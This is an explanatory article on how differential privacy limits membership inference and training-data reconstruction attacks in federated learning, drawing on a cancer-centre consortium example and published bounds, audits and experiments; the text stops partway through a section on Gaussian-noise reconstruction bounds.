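# Differential Privacy, Membership Inference and Data Reconstruction in Federated Training

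## Two privacy attacks, differential privacy and federated training

Federated training, or federated learning, lets several organisations (or several million phones) train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person. In training, engineers usually obtain it by adding random noise. The two are often used together because the changes participants send can reveal information about their private records.

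The Cancer AI Alliance is a working example of federated training. Four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) built a shared platform, and Fred Hutch (2026) describes eight pilot projects on it. In one, Clemens Grassberger wants to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit most from early radiation. He plans to choose the model's structure using Fred Hutch data, then send the model to the other centres. Each will train it on about 70% of its own de-identified records and test it on the rest. The platform's first dataset covers more than a million patients (The ASCO Post, *AI as collaborator in cancer research and in clinical care*). The records can include age, smoking history, genetics and MRI scans (Fred Hutch, *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data*, 2025).

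An outsider who obtains the finished bone model could violate a particular patient's privacy in two quite different ways.

The outsider might use membership inference to learn that she was in the training data. In this attack, the attacker already has a record, or something close to it, and learns only whether it was used for training. For the bone model, that comes close to learning a diagnosis, since presumably only people with advanced cancer supply its training records.

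The outsider might instead start without her MRI scan and recover a picture of it. This attack is called reconstruction, and it outputs the content of a training record, exactly or within a stated error. An imperfect picture can still do harm. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives the example of a photograph in which the attacker gets the background wrong but the car's licence plate right, and treats the choice of error threshold as a policy question for each application.

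How sensitive membership is depends on what puts a record in the dataset. Balle and colleagues give health data as the typical sensitive case, because a record's presence may itself show that someone was tested or treated for a condition. They contrast this with a model trained on pictures that people shared privately on a social network. Membership in the network may already be public, so inferring it reveals little, but people still wouldn't want their pictures reconstructed. Membership inference also has legitimate uses. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that an auditor can use it to check whether a company deleted someone's data on request.

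### A federated round, and who can watch it

The participants in federated training go by the name of clients, whether they are hospitals or phones. The model is a list of d numbers, its parameters; call the current list G. Following Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, one round goes like this:

1. The server picks M clients and sends each of them G. With phones, M runs from hundreds to thousands. With hospitals or banks it is more like five to ten.
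2. Each client trains the model on its own records. It computes a gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the model's error), takes a step that way, and may repeat this many times.
3. Each client sends back an update Δᵢ, the difference between its trained copy and G.
4. The server averages the updates into a new model, G′ = G + Σ wᵢΔᵢ, where the weight wᵢ is usually the client's share of all the records.

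If a hospital with 300 patients raises some parameter by 0.4 and a hospital with 100 patients lowers it by 0.4, that parameter is 0.2 higher in the new model. The cycle repeats for T rounds, until the model stops improving.

Federated learning keeps every record in its hospital, but this does not by itself guarantee anonymity. Dana-Farber's description of it as a method that "preserves anonymity of individual data" is therefore too generous. Each update is computed from the client's records, and in many settings researchers have reconstructed the records from the update, an attack known as gradient inversion. Some leaks are easy to exploit. When a client trains a table of word representations on one batch of sentences, the gradient is zero for every word that does not occur in the batch, so a server that receives the gradient can tell which words did.

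Four kinds of observer matter, and they see different amounts.

| Observer | What they see | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The model in every round and each client's update, or only the sum of the updates if the clients use a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation | The model that goes out, possibly a different one for each client |
| Another client | The averaged model in each round it joins | Its own updates |
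| Eavesdropper on the network | Whatever travels unencrypted between clients and server | Nothing, if it only listens |
| User of the final model | The finished parameters, or only the model's answers | Nothing in training |

Bai and colleagues note that in centralised training, most membership attacks come from people in the bottom row, who usually see only the model's outputs. Federated training adds insiders who watch the model change from round to round, and some of them can interfere with it.

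### The guarantee

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one unit of data: our patient's record, say, is in D and missing from D′. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

D and D′ can be swapped, so the bound holds in both directions. The probabilities come from the algorithm's random noise. The inequality does not depend on the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

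S can be any outcome an observer might care about, such as "the model is unusually confident about this patient's scan". If this happens in 1% of training runs without her record, then, ignoring δ, it happens in at most about 1.1% of runs with her record at ε = 0.1, and in at most about 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the inequality allows the probability to rise from 1% to 100%. People call ε a privacy budget because it limits the total privacy loss that training may incur, and a larger budget gives a weaker guarantee.

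The δ term allows for failure of the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) says δ should be negligible, and in particular smaller than one divided by the number of records. An algorithm that publishes one record chosen at random from n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it reveals a complete record every time it runs. For a million patients, δ therefore has to be well under one in a million.

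The definition doesn't specify what counts as one unit of data, and the meaning of the guarantee depends on this choice, called the unit of privacy. Record-level privacy protects one record, while client-level privacy protects everything that one participant holds. On phones the client is usually a person, so the client-level guarantee is the one a user would expect. In a hospital consortium the client is the hospital, and hiding whether one of four hospitals took part would require a great deal of noise. Record-level privacy is the natural choice there, but it protects each scan separately, so for a patient with ten scans in the data, ε for all ten together may be ten times as large.

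To get such a guarantee, an engineer has to make sure that no single unit can move the result very far and then add enough noise to cover the movement that remains. The usual recipe is the Gaussian mechanism with clipping. Clipping shortens each contribution g to at most a fixed length C, the clipping norm, and keeps its direction:

g → g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

With C = 1, an update of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and an update of length 0.3 stays as it is. The algorithm then sums the clipped contributions and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum. The noise multiplier σ is therefore the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the largest possible length of a contribution. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses σ for the standard deviation itself. In federated training, the contributions may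 be whole client updates or the gradients of single records, depending on the unit of privacy. Gradient descent that clips and adds noise in this way at every step is called DP-SGD.

For Gaussian noise there is a more convenient way to state the budget, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke introduced in 2016 as zero-concentrated differential privacy. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, use it throughout. An algorithm satisfies it with budget ρ if, for every pair D and D′ and every number α > 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between A(D) and A(D′) is at most ρα. Rényi divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are: it is zero when they coincide, and a higher α gives more weight to the rare outputs that would give a person away. Between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation s, whose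 centres lie a distance r apart, it equals αr²/(2s²). Removing one unit from the clipped sum moves the centre by at most C, and s is σC, so C cancels and

ρ = 1/(2σ²)

for one round in which every client takes part. Doubling the noise cuts ρ to a quarter. Replacing a unit with a different one can move the sum by 2C, which makes ρ four times as large, so two published budgets are comparable only if both count the same kind of change. A budget of ρ also implies an (ε, δ) guarantee, with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Cairney-Leeming and colleagues give a sense of the scale: ρ of about 1.05 corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

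Two properties make the definition usable over a long training run, and the first is composition. If an observer sees the outputs of two private computations on the same data, the factors e^ε multiply, so the two ε's add up. The two δ's add up too. This holds even if the second computation depends on the result of the first, as it does in training. Simple addition gives a valid but loose bound. Zhao and colleagues note that over a whole training run it gives a huge ε, while more careful accounting can prove values of 10 or less for the same algorithm. The ρ measure avoids much of this looseness, since T rounds at ρ each add up to exactly Tρ under the Gaussian mechanism with full participation.

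The other property is that later computation cannot weaken the guarantee. Let f be anything done with the released model, such as fine-tuning it, querying it or running an attack on it. The result f(A(D)) lands in a set S exactly when the model itself lands in the set of models that f maps into S, and the inequality already covers that set. The guarantee therefore holds against future attacks as well as existing ones. It covers only what people compute from the noisy output, so it does not protect an update from a server that sees it before the noise is added.

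### Why the two attacks seem to come apart

Reconstruction is harder for an attacker than membership inference. Balle and colleagues make this precise with an informed adversary, who knows every training record except the target. Suppose this attacker is told that the target is one of two candidates, and can reconstruct it with an error smaller than half the distance between them. The attacker can then run the reconstruction and correctly pick the nearer candidate. Preventing membership inference therefore also prevents reconstruction this accurate.

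The implication does not run the other way in general, as Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, point out. A membership test is a way of checking a guess. An attacker who can check any MRI scan against the model still has to come up with the right scan to check, and there are far too many possible scans to try them all. (Levi and Dagan do prove the converse for an attacker who gets to design the distribution that the data come from, which is a lot to grant.)

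A guarantee against membership inference should also cover reconstruction, but much of the literature on federated training claims that it doesn't. In *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) grant that differential privacy gives provable protection against membership inference, but write that it "still cannot defend against" reconstruction. A paper by You and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion about noise that each client adds itself.

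Tan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that ε limits the risk of reconstruction. First, their attacker tries to recover the whole distribution of one client's data, while differential privacy limits the effect of changing one data point. This is a fair point about the unit of privacy in record-level guarantees, but it does not show that an attacker can rebuild a protected record. Second, they observe that two runs of DP-SGD with the same budget but different batch sizes can differ in how often reconstruction succeeds. This seems right too, and it shows that ε is an imprecise measure of the risk, but ε could still set a ceiling on the success rate that holds for both runs.

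The better objection is that the argument from membership to reconstruction needs a budget small enough to stop membership inference, and such budgets reduce accuracy considerably. Zhao and colleagues cite a small image classifier whose accuracy fell from 86% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. Developers who can't accept that loss use larger budgets, at which an informed attacker may well be able to infer membership. The argument then implies nothing about reconstruction, which has to be bounded directly.

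The direct results so far are fairly encouraging. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε much too large to stop an informed membership attack still stopped their best reconstruction attacks on image classifiers. For linear regression, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found that membership inference starts to succeed at a ρ of around 1, and reconstruction at a ρ of around s, the effective dimension of the data (the number of independent directions in which the records vary). For images, s can be large, although it is often far below the number of pixels.

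## How differential privacy limits membership inference

An attacker who wants to know whether our bone-cancer patient was in the training data must guess from the model whether the hospitals trained it on D, which includes her record, or on D′, which is D without her record. This is a hypothesis test, and two numbers describe how well the attacker does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that the attacker answers "member" when she is one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance of the same answer when she isn't.

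Let S be the set of models that lead this attacker to answer "member". Then the TPR is Pr[A(D) ∈ S], the FPR is Pr[A(D′) ∈ S], and the definition of differential privacy becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Every attack corresponds to some set S, so the bound applies to all of them.

Low false-positive rates matter most in practice. If one in a hundred candidate patients is a member and the attacker wrongly accuses 10% of the others, nearly all the accusations are false. At an FPR of 1%, and neglecting δ, the bound caps the TPR at 2.7% for ε = 1 and 54.6% for ε = 4, and sets no limit for ε = 8. Swapping D and D′ and applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality,

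1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ,

but at ε = 8 it only requires the attacker to miss about 3 members in 10,000.

The two inequalities together also limit accuracy. Suppose a fair coin decides whether her record goes in. The attacker's accuracy is then (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. Adding the inequalities puts twice the accuracy on the left, and e^ε times twice the error rate, plus 2δ, on the right. Rearranging gives

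accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

If δ is neglected, the bound on attack accuracy is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) traces the history of this formula. The first version, from 2018, was e^ε/2, which exceeds 100% once ε is above 0.69. A 2019 improvement gave 82% at ε = 1, and the current formula followed in 2020. No tighter bound is possible from ε alone, because a simple algorithm called randomised response reaches this one. It publishes the true answer to "was this person in the data?" with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the wrong answer otherwise.

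Assuming that half the candidates are members favours the attacker. By Bayes' rule, an ε guarantee multiplies the attacker's prior odds by at most e^ε. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, then at ε = 4 an accusation is right at most about 36% of the time. Thudi and colleagues propose lowering the prior odds by drawing the training set at random from a much larger pool. On two standard image datasets, this weakened LiRA, a leading attack, more than reducing ε did. LiRA compares a model's loss on a record with the losses expected of models trained with and without it. Random selection hides only which people in the pool the hospitals picked. If everyone in the pool has advanced cancer, learning that someone is in the pool reveals their diagnosis.

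### The same ε, very different risks

The 99.97% figure at ε = 8 is correct for randomised response but far too pessimistic for the Gaussian noise that engineers use in training.

Take one round with full participation. Her contribution moves the sum by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction. An attacker who knows everyone else's contributions can subtract them. Only the component along her contribution is then informative, because the noise in all other directions is the same in both worlds. Divided by σC, this component is one draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 if she was absent and on at most μ = 1/σ if she was present. Since ρ = 1/(2σ²), this means

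μ = √(2ρ).

Over T rounds the ρ's add up, so μ grows to √T/σ.

The attacker's best strategy is to answer "member" when the number exceeds some threshold. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that no other test with the same FPR has a higher TPR.) Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the best achievable rate is

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

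The Gaussian trade-off curve gives the highest true positive rate an attacker can reach at each false positive rate when distinguishing two unit-variance normal distributions whose means are μ apart. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if no membership inference attack can rise above this curve. When a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the best threshold for telling the two distributions apart is halfway between their means, which gives an accuracy of Φ(μ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

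A privacy budget of ρ ≈ 1.05, which the standard conversion turns into (8, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy, gives μ = 1.45. No attacker can then exceed an accuracy of about 77%, or a TPR of 19% at an FPR of 1%.

The gap arises because ε describes the most revealing outputs, which are extremely rare with Gaussian noise. Each output multiplies the attacker's odds by some factor. When the target is in the data, the logarithm of that factor is normally distributed with mean ρ and standard deviation μ. A typical output therefore multiplies the odds by about e^1.05, or roughly 3. A factor of e^8 occurs in fewer than one in a million runs.

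The conversion formula is also somewhat loose. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact correspondence, which matches (8, 10⁻⁵) to μ = 1.67. A mechanism with ρ = 1.05 actually has an ε slightly under 7. The table uses the paper's exact values of μ at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ignores δ in the ε-only columns.

| ε | μ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from ε alone | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, Gaussian curve | Highest accuracy, from ε alone | Highest accuracy, Gaussian curve |
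|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 73% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 54.6% | 8.0% | 98% | 68% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 26% | 99.97% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.00 | over 99.99% | 37% | over 99.99% | 84% |

The curve also explains why Cairney-Leeming and colleagues put the threshold for membership inference at a ρ of around 1. The highest possible accuracy is 59% at ρ = 0.1, 76% at ρ = 1 and nearly 99% at ρ = 10.

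DP-SGD usually trains on a random sample of the records at each step, so its trade-off curve is close to Gaussian but not exactly so. Gomez and colleagues examined the settings of a training run that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, at (8, 10⁻⁵). At an FPR of 10%, the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow a TPR above 99.9%, while the exact curve allows 61%. A Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57 fits the exact curve almost perfectly. As a rule of thumb, they expect a good fit whenever σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps.

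Some researchers recommend that developers report μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, partly because values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. But a reader who has only the (ε, δ) pair can't assume a Gaussian curve, since for every such pair with δ above zero, some algorithm satisfies it and has no finite μ. Publishing one random record is one example. So if a federated project announces "ε = 8" without its noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of rounds, outsiders can't tell whether the ceiling on attack accuracy is 80% or 99.97%.

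### Why real attacks fall short

Even the 80% figure applies to an attacker who knows every other record and sees every noisy step. Attackers in the literature usually have much less information, and they often do little better than guessing, even when ε is so large that the formal guarantee looks meaningless.

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a less informed attacker, who knows a parent set of 2n people and that a random half of them were in the training data, but not which half. The paper keeps the inequality from differential privacy but takes its probabilities over the random choice of records as well as the noise. The resulting parameter, ε̃, is never larger than ε, and it limits this attacker's accuracy to e^ε̃/(1 + e^ε̃).

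The practical parameter ε̃, which limits the accuracy of a practical attacker, can be far smaller than ε. In one simulation, the algorithm had to pick, from 32 candidate points, one lying close to six data points, which were drawn from a parent set that included two extreme outliers. With ε = 10, a worst-case attacker could in principle be right more than 99.99% of the time, but ε̃ was about 0.12, which caps a practical attacker's accuracy at 53%. An attacker who knows that an outlier is in the data can account for its effect and look for the effect of the target. The practical attacker can't do this as well because they don't know which outliers are in the data.

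This explanation seems sound, but it only weakly supports a choice of privacy budget for federated training. The simulations estimate centres and means of small datasets, and the results depend on the data. One of the Gaussian examples uses a δ of 0.01 for 100 records, which is far too lax. More importantly, ε̃ doesn't add up over successive releases as ε does, because each release may reduce the attacker's uncertainty. Federated training releases a new model every round. Lowy and colleagues say they don't propose ε̃ as a substitute for differential privacy. They also prove that the two notions coincide when n = 1, so a client that adds noise to an update computed from a single record gets no extra protection from the attacker's uncertainty about other people's records.

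Real attackers also have less control than the theory assumes, and privacy audits measure how much this matters. An audit uses the hypothesis-testing bound to infer a lower limit on ε from an attack's success. For example, a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 1% implies that ε is at least ln(30), or about 3.4. The auditor creates an artificial record called a canary, such as a blank or mislabelled image, trains hundreds of models with and without it, and tests how reliably an attack can detect it from the models.

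*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors have come within about 30% of the proven ε in several settings, most clearly when they can choose the canary's gradient, which leaves little room to tighten the proofs for that attacker. The gap was larger in the paper's own experiments, where the attacker could only plant an image and see the final model. With a proven ε of 10, audits using three kinds of canary on two image datasets measured values between 0.47 and 3.46. Each audit used 400 models and statistical shortcuts that tend to inflate the estimate.

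However, the true ε may be higher than 3.46. Modi and colleagues note that earlier auditors got close to the proven value even with planted images and only the final model, so a low measurement may just reflect a weak test. When they added a filter to DP-SGD that discards the records with the most extreme gradients in every epoch, the measured ε often fell to about zero. The proven ε stayed the same, and accuracy barely changed in nearly all of their runs. They conclude that either the filtered algorithm is more private than the theory can prove, or auditors need better tests.

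Tests of a defence against existing attacks may miss weaknesses that later attacks exploit. HAMP, a defence without a formal guarantee, hides how confident a model is in its answers, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence. Researchers later built an attack that uses only the predicted labels. When Modi and colleagues reran it against HAMP, it found 28.5% of the planted mislabelled images at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

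A company that trains a model alone can limit attackers to the weaker position by computing all the gradients itself and publishing only the final model. A federated project can't, because its clients see the model change during training, and a malicious server can tamper with the model, which changes the gradient that a patient's record produces. The federated attacker is therefore closer to the worst case than most of the attackers in these experiments.

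### Membership attacks on federated models

In 2022, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro were the first to test differential privacy against an attacker with this kind of inside access, in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. They used CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes), Purchase100 (shopping records) and Texas100 (hospital discharge records), and divided each dataset equally among four participants. The attacker was either the server or one of the participants, and could see the model's internals.

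In the active form of the attack, the attacker changes the model to raise its error on the target record. If a participant holds this record, their next round of training sharply reduces the error, and the attacker notices the drop. When the server is the attacker, it also withholds other participants' updates from the victim, so the victim's model retains more of the victim's own data.

The study tested two defences. In local differential privacy, each participant ran DP-SGD on its own records, with a record-level ε of 8.6. In central differential privacy, a trusted server clipped the participants' updates and added noise to the aggregate, with a client-level ε of 5.8. Both used δ = 10⁻⁵. Naseri and colleagues had first searched for budgets that left the model usable. The table shows the active attack's accuracy, for which random guessing would score 50%.

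| Dataset | Defence | Model accuracy | Attack by server | Attack by participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| | Local | 68% | 53% | 55% |
| | Central | 69% | (trusted) | 52% |
| Purchase100 | None | 84% | 82% | 68% |
| | Local | 65% | 62% | 54% |
| | Central | 70% | (trusted) | 55% |
| Texas100 | None | 56% | 71% | 66% |
| | Local | 48% | 59% | 58% |
| | Central | 45% | (trusted) | 52% |

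The formula for ε alone would have allowed more than 99% in every protected case. Clipping without noise did almost nothing: on CIFAR-100 it lowered the participant's active attack from 75% to 74%. Naseri and colleagues concluded that differential privacy can defend against this attack without destroying the model's usefulness, though a loss of 8 to 19 points of accuracy is a lot to pay. (Their other privacy attack, property inference, looks for traits of a whole group of records, and neither defence stopped it at a budget that left the model useful.)

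The results are dated because the attack was designed for unprotected models and did not account for the noise, and because the study reported only average accuracy, which can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 2% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy of 50.5%.

Later work on federated models has mostly measured ε directly. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) uses canary records crafted by a strong attacker to measure how much image and language models leak, one training round at a time. In realistic federated settings, the measured ε per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical bound.

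*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) instead adds canary clients, which take part in training like real ones but send a random vector, scaled to the clipping norm, each time they are selected. After training, the auditor measures how closely the final model aligns with each canary's vector. Random vectors in millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so a single training run can include many canaries. On the plain Gaussian mechanism, the method's estimates almost exactly matched the theoretical ε values of 10, 3 and 1. The theoretical budget for the noise itself is therefore accurate, and the gap that Maddock and colleagues found probably comes from limits on what a realistic attacker can do.

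*Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) reports that three standard membership inference attacks reached up to 61% accuracy on unprotected models. With noise, two of the three did no better than guessing at every privacy budget tested, and even at ε = 9 the defence substantially reduced the attacker's true-positive rate. However, because the attacks were at most 61% accurate without protection, noise had little accuracy to remove.

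A red-team exercise run in 2025 by the US standards agency NIST is more revealing, because the attackers were competing to break the defence. Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants, and the attacker had only a few dozen records for each client. Models can easily memorise datasets with so few records and so many variables. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the winning attack on the unprotected and lightly protected models. The attack assumes that the server colludes with one client. Seven different attack models each score a record, and an eighth, trained on the colluding client's known members, combines their scores with the target model's loss.

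De Carvalho Bertoli compared this combination with a simplified version of LiRA on the one client whose membership was fully known. At ε = 200 and an FPR of at most 1%, the simplified LiRA found none of the members, while the combined attack found 31% of them in the same model. That is four of only 13 members, so the exact rate is very uncertain. Still, testing only the simplified LiRA would have made ε = 200 look safe.

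At ε = 10, both attacks identified no members at an FPR of up to 3%. But in a simulation of the full federated training, de Carvalho Bertoli found that models at this budget never learned the task. After 50 rounds, their accuracy was between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four colours. Models at ε = 200 reached 80% to 85%, and unprotected models reached about 93%.

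## How the same guarantee limits reconstruction of a record

The seed-colour models needed privacy budgets too large to rule out membership inference, so reconstruction needs a separate limit. The useful limits compare the attacker's success with how well they could have guessed the record without the model.

Suppose an attacker wants to reconstruct our bone-cancer patient's record and already knows every other record in the training data. The prior is a probability distribution over possible records that describes the attacker's beliefs about hers before seeing the model. The hospitals train on all the records, including hers, and release a model θ, which the attacker uses to guess her record. An error function ℓ measures how far the guess is from her actual record, and the attack succeeds if the error is at most a threshold η.

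Balle and colleagues call a training algorithm (η, γ)-reconstruction robust for a given prior if no attack succeeds with probability above γ, whatever the other records are. The probability is taken over both the attacker's uncertainty about the target's record and the noise in training. The definition assumes that the attacker's prior is correct, which is cautious because a wrong prior can only weaken the best attack.

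For comparison, take an attacker who never sees the model and simply outputs the most promising guess. Their chance of success is the prior success

κ = max over guesses z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η],

where Z is her unknown record. If the attacker has narrowed her scan down to ten equally likely candidates and has to pick the right one, κ is 1/10.

Few real attackers know all the other records. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (*Attaxonomy*, 2024) define a weaker version of reconstruction robustness for an attacker who knows only the distribution the records come from, and also derive limits from ε for that case. A limit that holds against the informed attacker is safer to plan with.

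### The bound from Bayes' rule

Assume for now that training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, and that ε covers replacing her record with any other. Let p(θ | z) be the probability (or probability density) of releasing the model θ if her record is z, and let p(θ) be the average of p(θ | z) over the prior. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who has seen θ should believe that her record is z with probability

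Pr[Z = z | θ] = Pr[Z = z] · p(θ | z) / p(θ).

Differential privacy guarantees that p(θ | z) ≤ e^ε · p(θ | z′) for every alternative record z′. Averaging the right-hand side over the prior gives p(θ | z) ≤ e^ε · p(θ). Seeing the model therefore makes any particular record at most e^ε times as likely as before.

The attacker's guess succeeds if her record belongs to a certain set G, the records within η of the guess. Before the release, G had probability at most κ. Adding up the probabilities of the records in G gives at most κe^ε after the release, and so

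γ ≤ κe^ε.

Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* for phones that randomise their own data before sending it. Balle and colleagues later stated the bound for training algorithms and informed attackers. With δ = 0, the bound holds for every output, so no training run lets the attacker exceed it. Gaussian noise doesn't give this assurance because it produces revealing outputs in rare cases.

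The simple bound can exceed 100%, and a small change fixes that. Instead of the probability of G, consider its odds, meaning the probability of G divided by the probability of everything else. The same reasoning shows that the release multiplies these odds by at most e^ε. Converting the odds back to a probability gives

γ ≤ κe^ε / (1 + κ(e^ε − 1)).

*Beyond the Worst Case* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this bound that also covers attacks on many records at once. The table gives the bound for a single record.

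| What the attacker faces | κ | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely possibilities (membership) | 1/2 | 73% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| A shortlist of ten | 1/10 | 23% | 86% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| One chance in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003% | 0.0055% | 0.30% | 99.8% |

With κ = 1/2 the formula becomes e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the limit on the accuracy of membership inference from the previous section. Membership inference is thus the case in which the attacker chooses between only two possibilities, that her record was included or that it wasn't. The table's first and last rows use the same budgets and formula, and differ only in how much the attacker had left to find out.

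The attacker's chance stays below one half as long as ε is less than ln((1 − κ)/κ). This threshold is 0 for two equally likely possibilities, 2.2 for the shortlist of ten and 13.8 for the one-in-a-million guess. A budget of ε = 8 gives almost no protection to a patient whose scan is on the shortlist, but it limits the risk to 3 in 1,000 for someone whose record the attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing.

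Swanberg and colleagues also express the bound in bits. An ε-private algorithm has probability at most a of leaking log₂(e^ε(1/a − 1) + 1) bits about a uniformly random secret. At ε = 8, an attacker has at most a 1% chance of learning about 18 bits, or between five and six decimal digits.

The table's formula requires an ε that covers replacing a record. A published ε that covers only adding or removing a record may have to be doubled first, except in the first row if the question is whether her record was there.

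### Where the prior comes from

The bound from Balle and colleagues summarizes what an attacker knows in a single number, κ, which they regard as an advantage. But someone has to choose κ, and small differences in the scenario can change it greatly.

If a language model's training text contains a nine-digit number, and all nine-digit numbers are equally likely, κ is 10⁻⁹. Swanberg and colleagues point out that an attacker then has very little chance of recovering the number at any ε below 17. Their formula limits that chance to 2.4% at ε = 17. This effectively rules out a well-known attack that extracted random numbers planted in a model's training data.

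A nine-digit password is easier to guess than a random nine-digit number, since many people choose 123456789. Swanberg and colleagues model the popularity of such passwords with Zipf's law, which makes the probability of the k-th most common password proportional to 1/k^1.1. The most common password then has a probability of about 11%. At ε = 4, the limit on the attacker's success is 87% for a nine-digit password, compared with about 1 in 18 million for a random number of the same length.

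The error threshold also matters. Suppose an attacker knows only that a record lies somewhere in a 20-dimensional ball, with all positions equally likely. The prior probability of landing within half the ball's radius of the record is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, while the probability of landing within nine-tenths of the radius is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Changing how accurate a reconstruction must be to count as harmful can therefore move the patient from the bottom row of the table to the middle one.

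Using one κ for all attacks is also flawed, because κ is the prior probability of the most likely guess. If 11% of people use the password 123456789, an attack that always guesses it has a higher success rate than one that recovers rare passwords in 5% of runs, but the second attack is far more worrying. Swanberg and colleagues instead use the prior probability of the guess the attacker actually makes, so when the attacker guesses a rare password, its tiny prior gives a correspondingly small limit on the chance that the guess is right.

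Estimating a prior for realistic data is hard. Swanberg and colleagues masked names in a collection of company emails, then used a public language model to estimate how likely each name was, given the surrounding text. An attacker with a better language model or the company's staff list would have a higher κ. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, warn that an organisation could also choose a low prior to make its release look safe. It seems sensible for a consortium of hospitals to publish the limit for several values of κ, including one for an insurer or employer who already holds part of a patient's file.

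### Tighter limits for Gaussian noise

Training with Gaussian noise never satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, so the table above doesn't apply to it directly. Balle and colleagues handle this case with Rényi divergence. For an algorithm with budget ρ, they prove that γ ≤ (κe^(αρ))^((α−1)/α) for every α > 1. The best choice, α = √(ln(1/κ)/ρ), gives

γ ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²),

as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). Above that point the bound is 100%.

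This is valid but not tight, and there is a more direct argument. Any reconstruction attack can serve as a membership test that classifies a record z as part of the training data if the attack's output matches z.

First imagine training without her record. The model then contains nothing specific to her, so the attack matches her record with probability at most κ, averaged over the prior. In the language of membership tests, the average false-positive rate is at most κ. Now put her record into the training data. The probability that the attack matches it is the test's true-positive rate, and this can't be higher than the best true-positive rate that any membership attack achieves at the same false-positive rate. The curve of best achievable rates rises and bends downwards, so averaging over possible records can't lift the attacker above the curve's height at κ. Therefore

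γ ≤ the highest TPR that any membership attack can reach at an FPR of κ.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, introduced a bound of this kind and called the curve the blow-up function. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, recognised that the blow-up function is the power of a membership test, and derived a closed formula for Gaussian noise with full participation:

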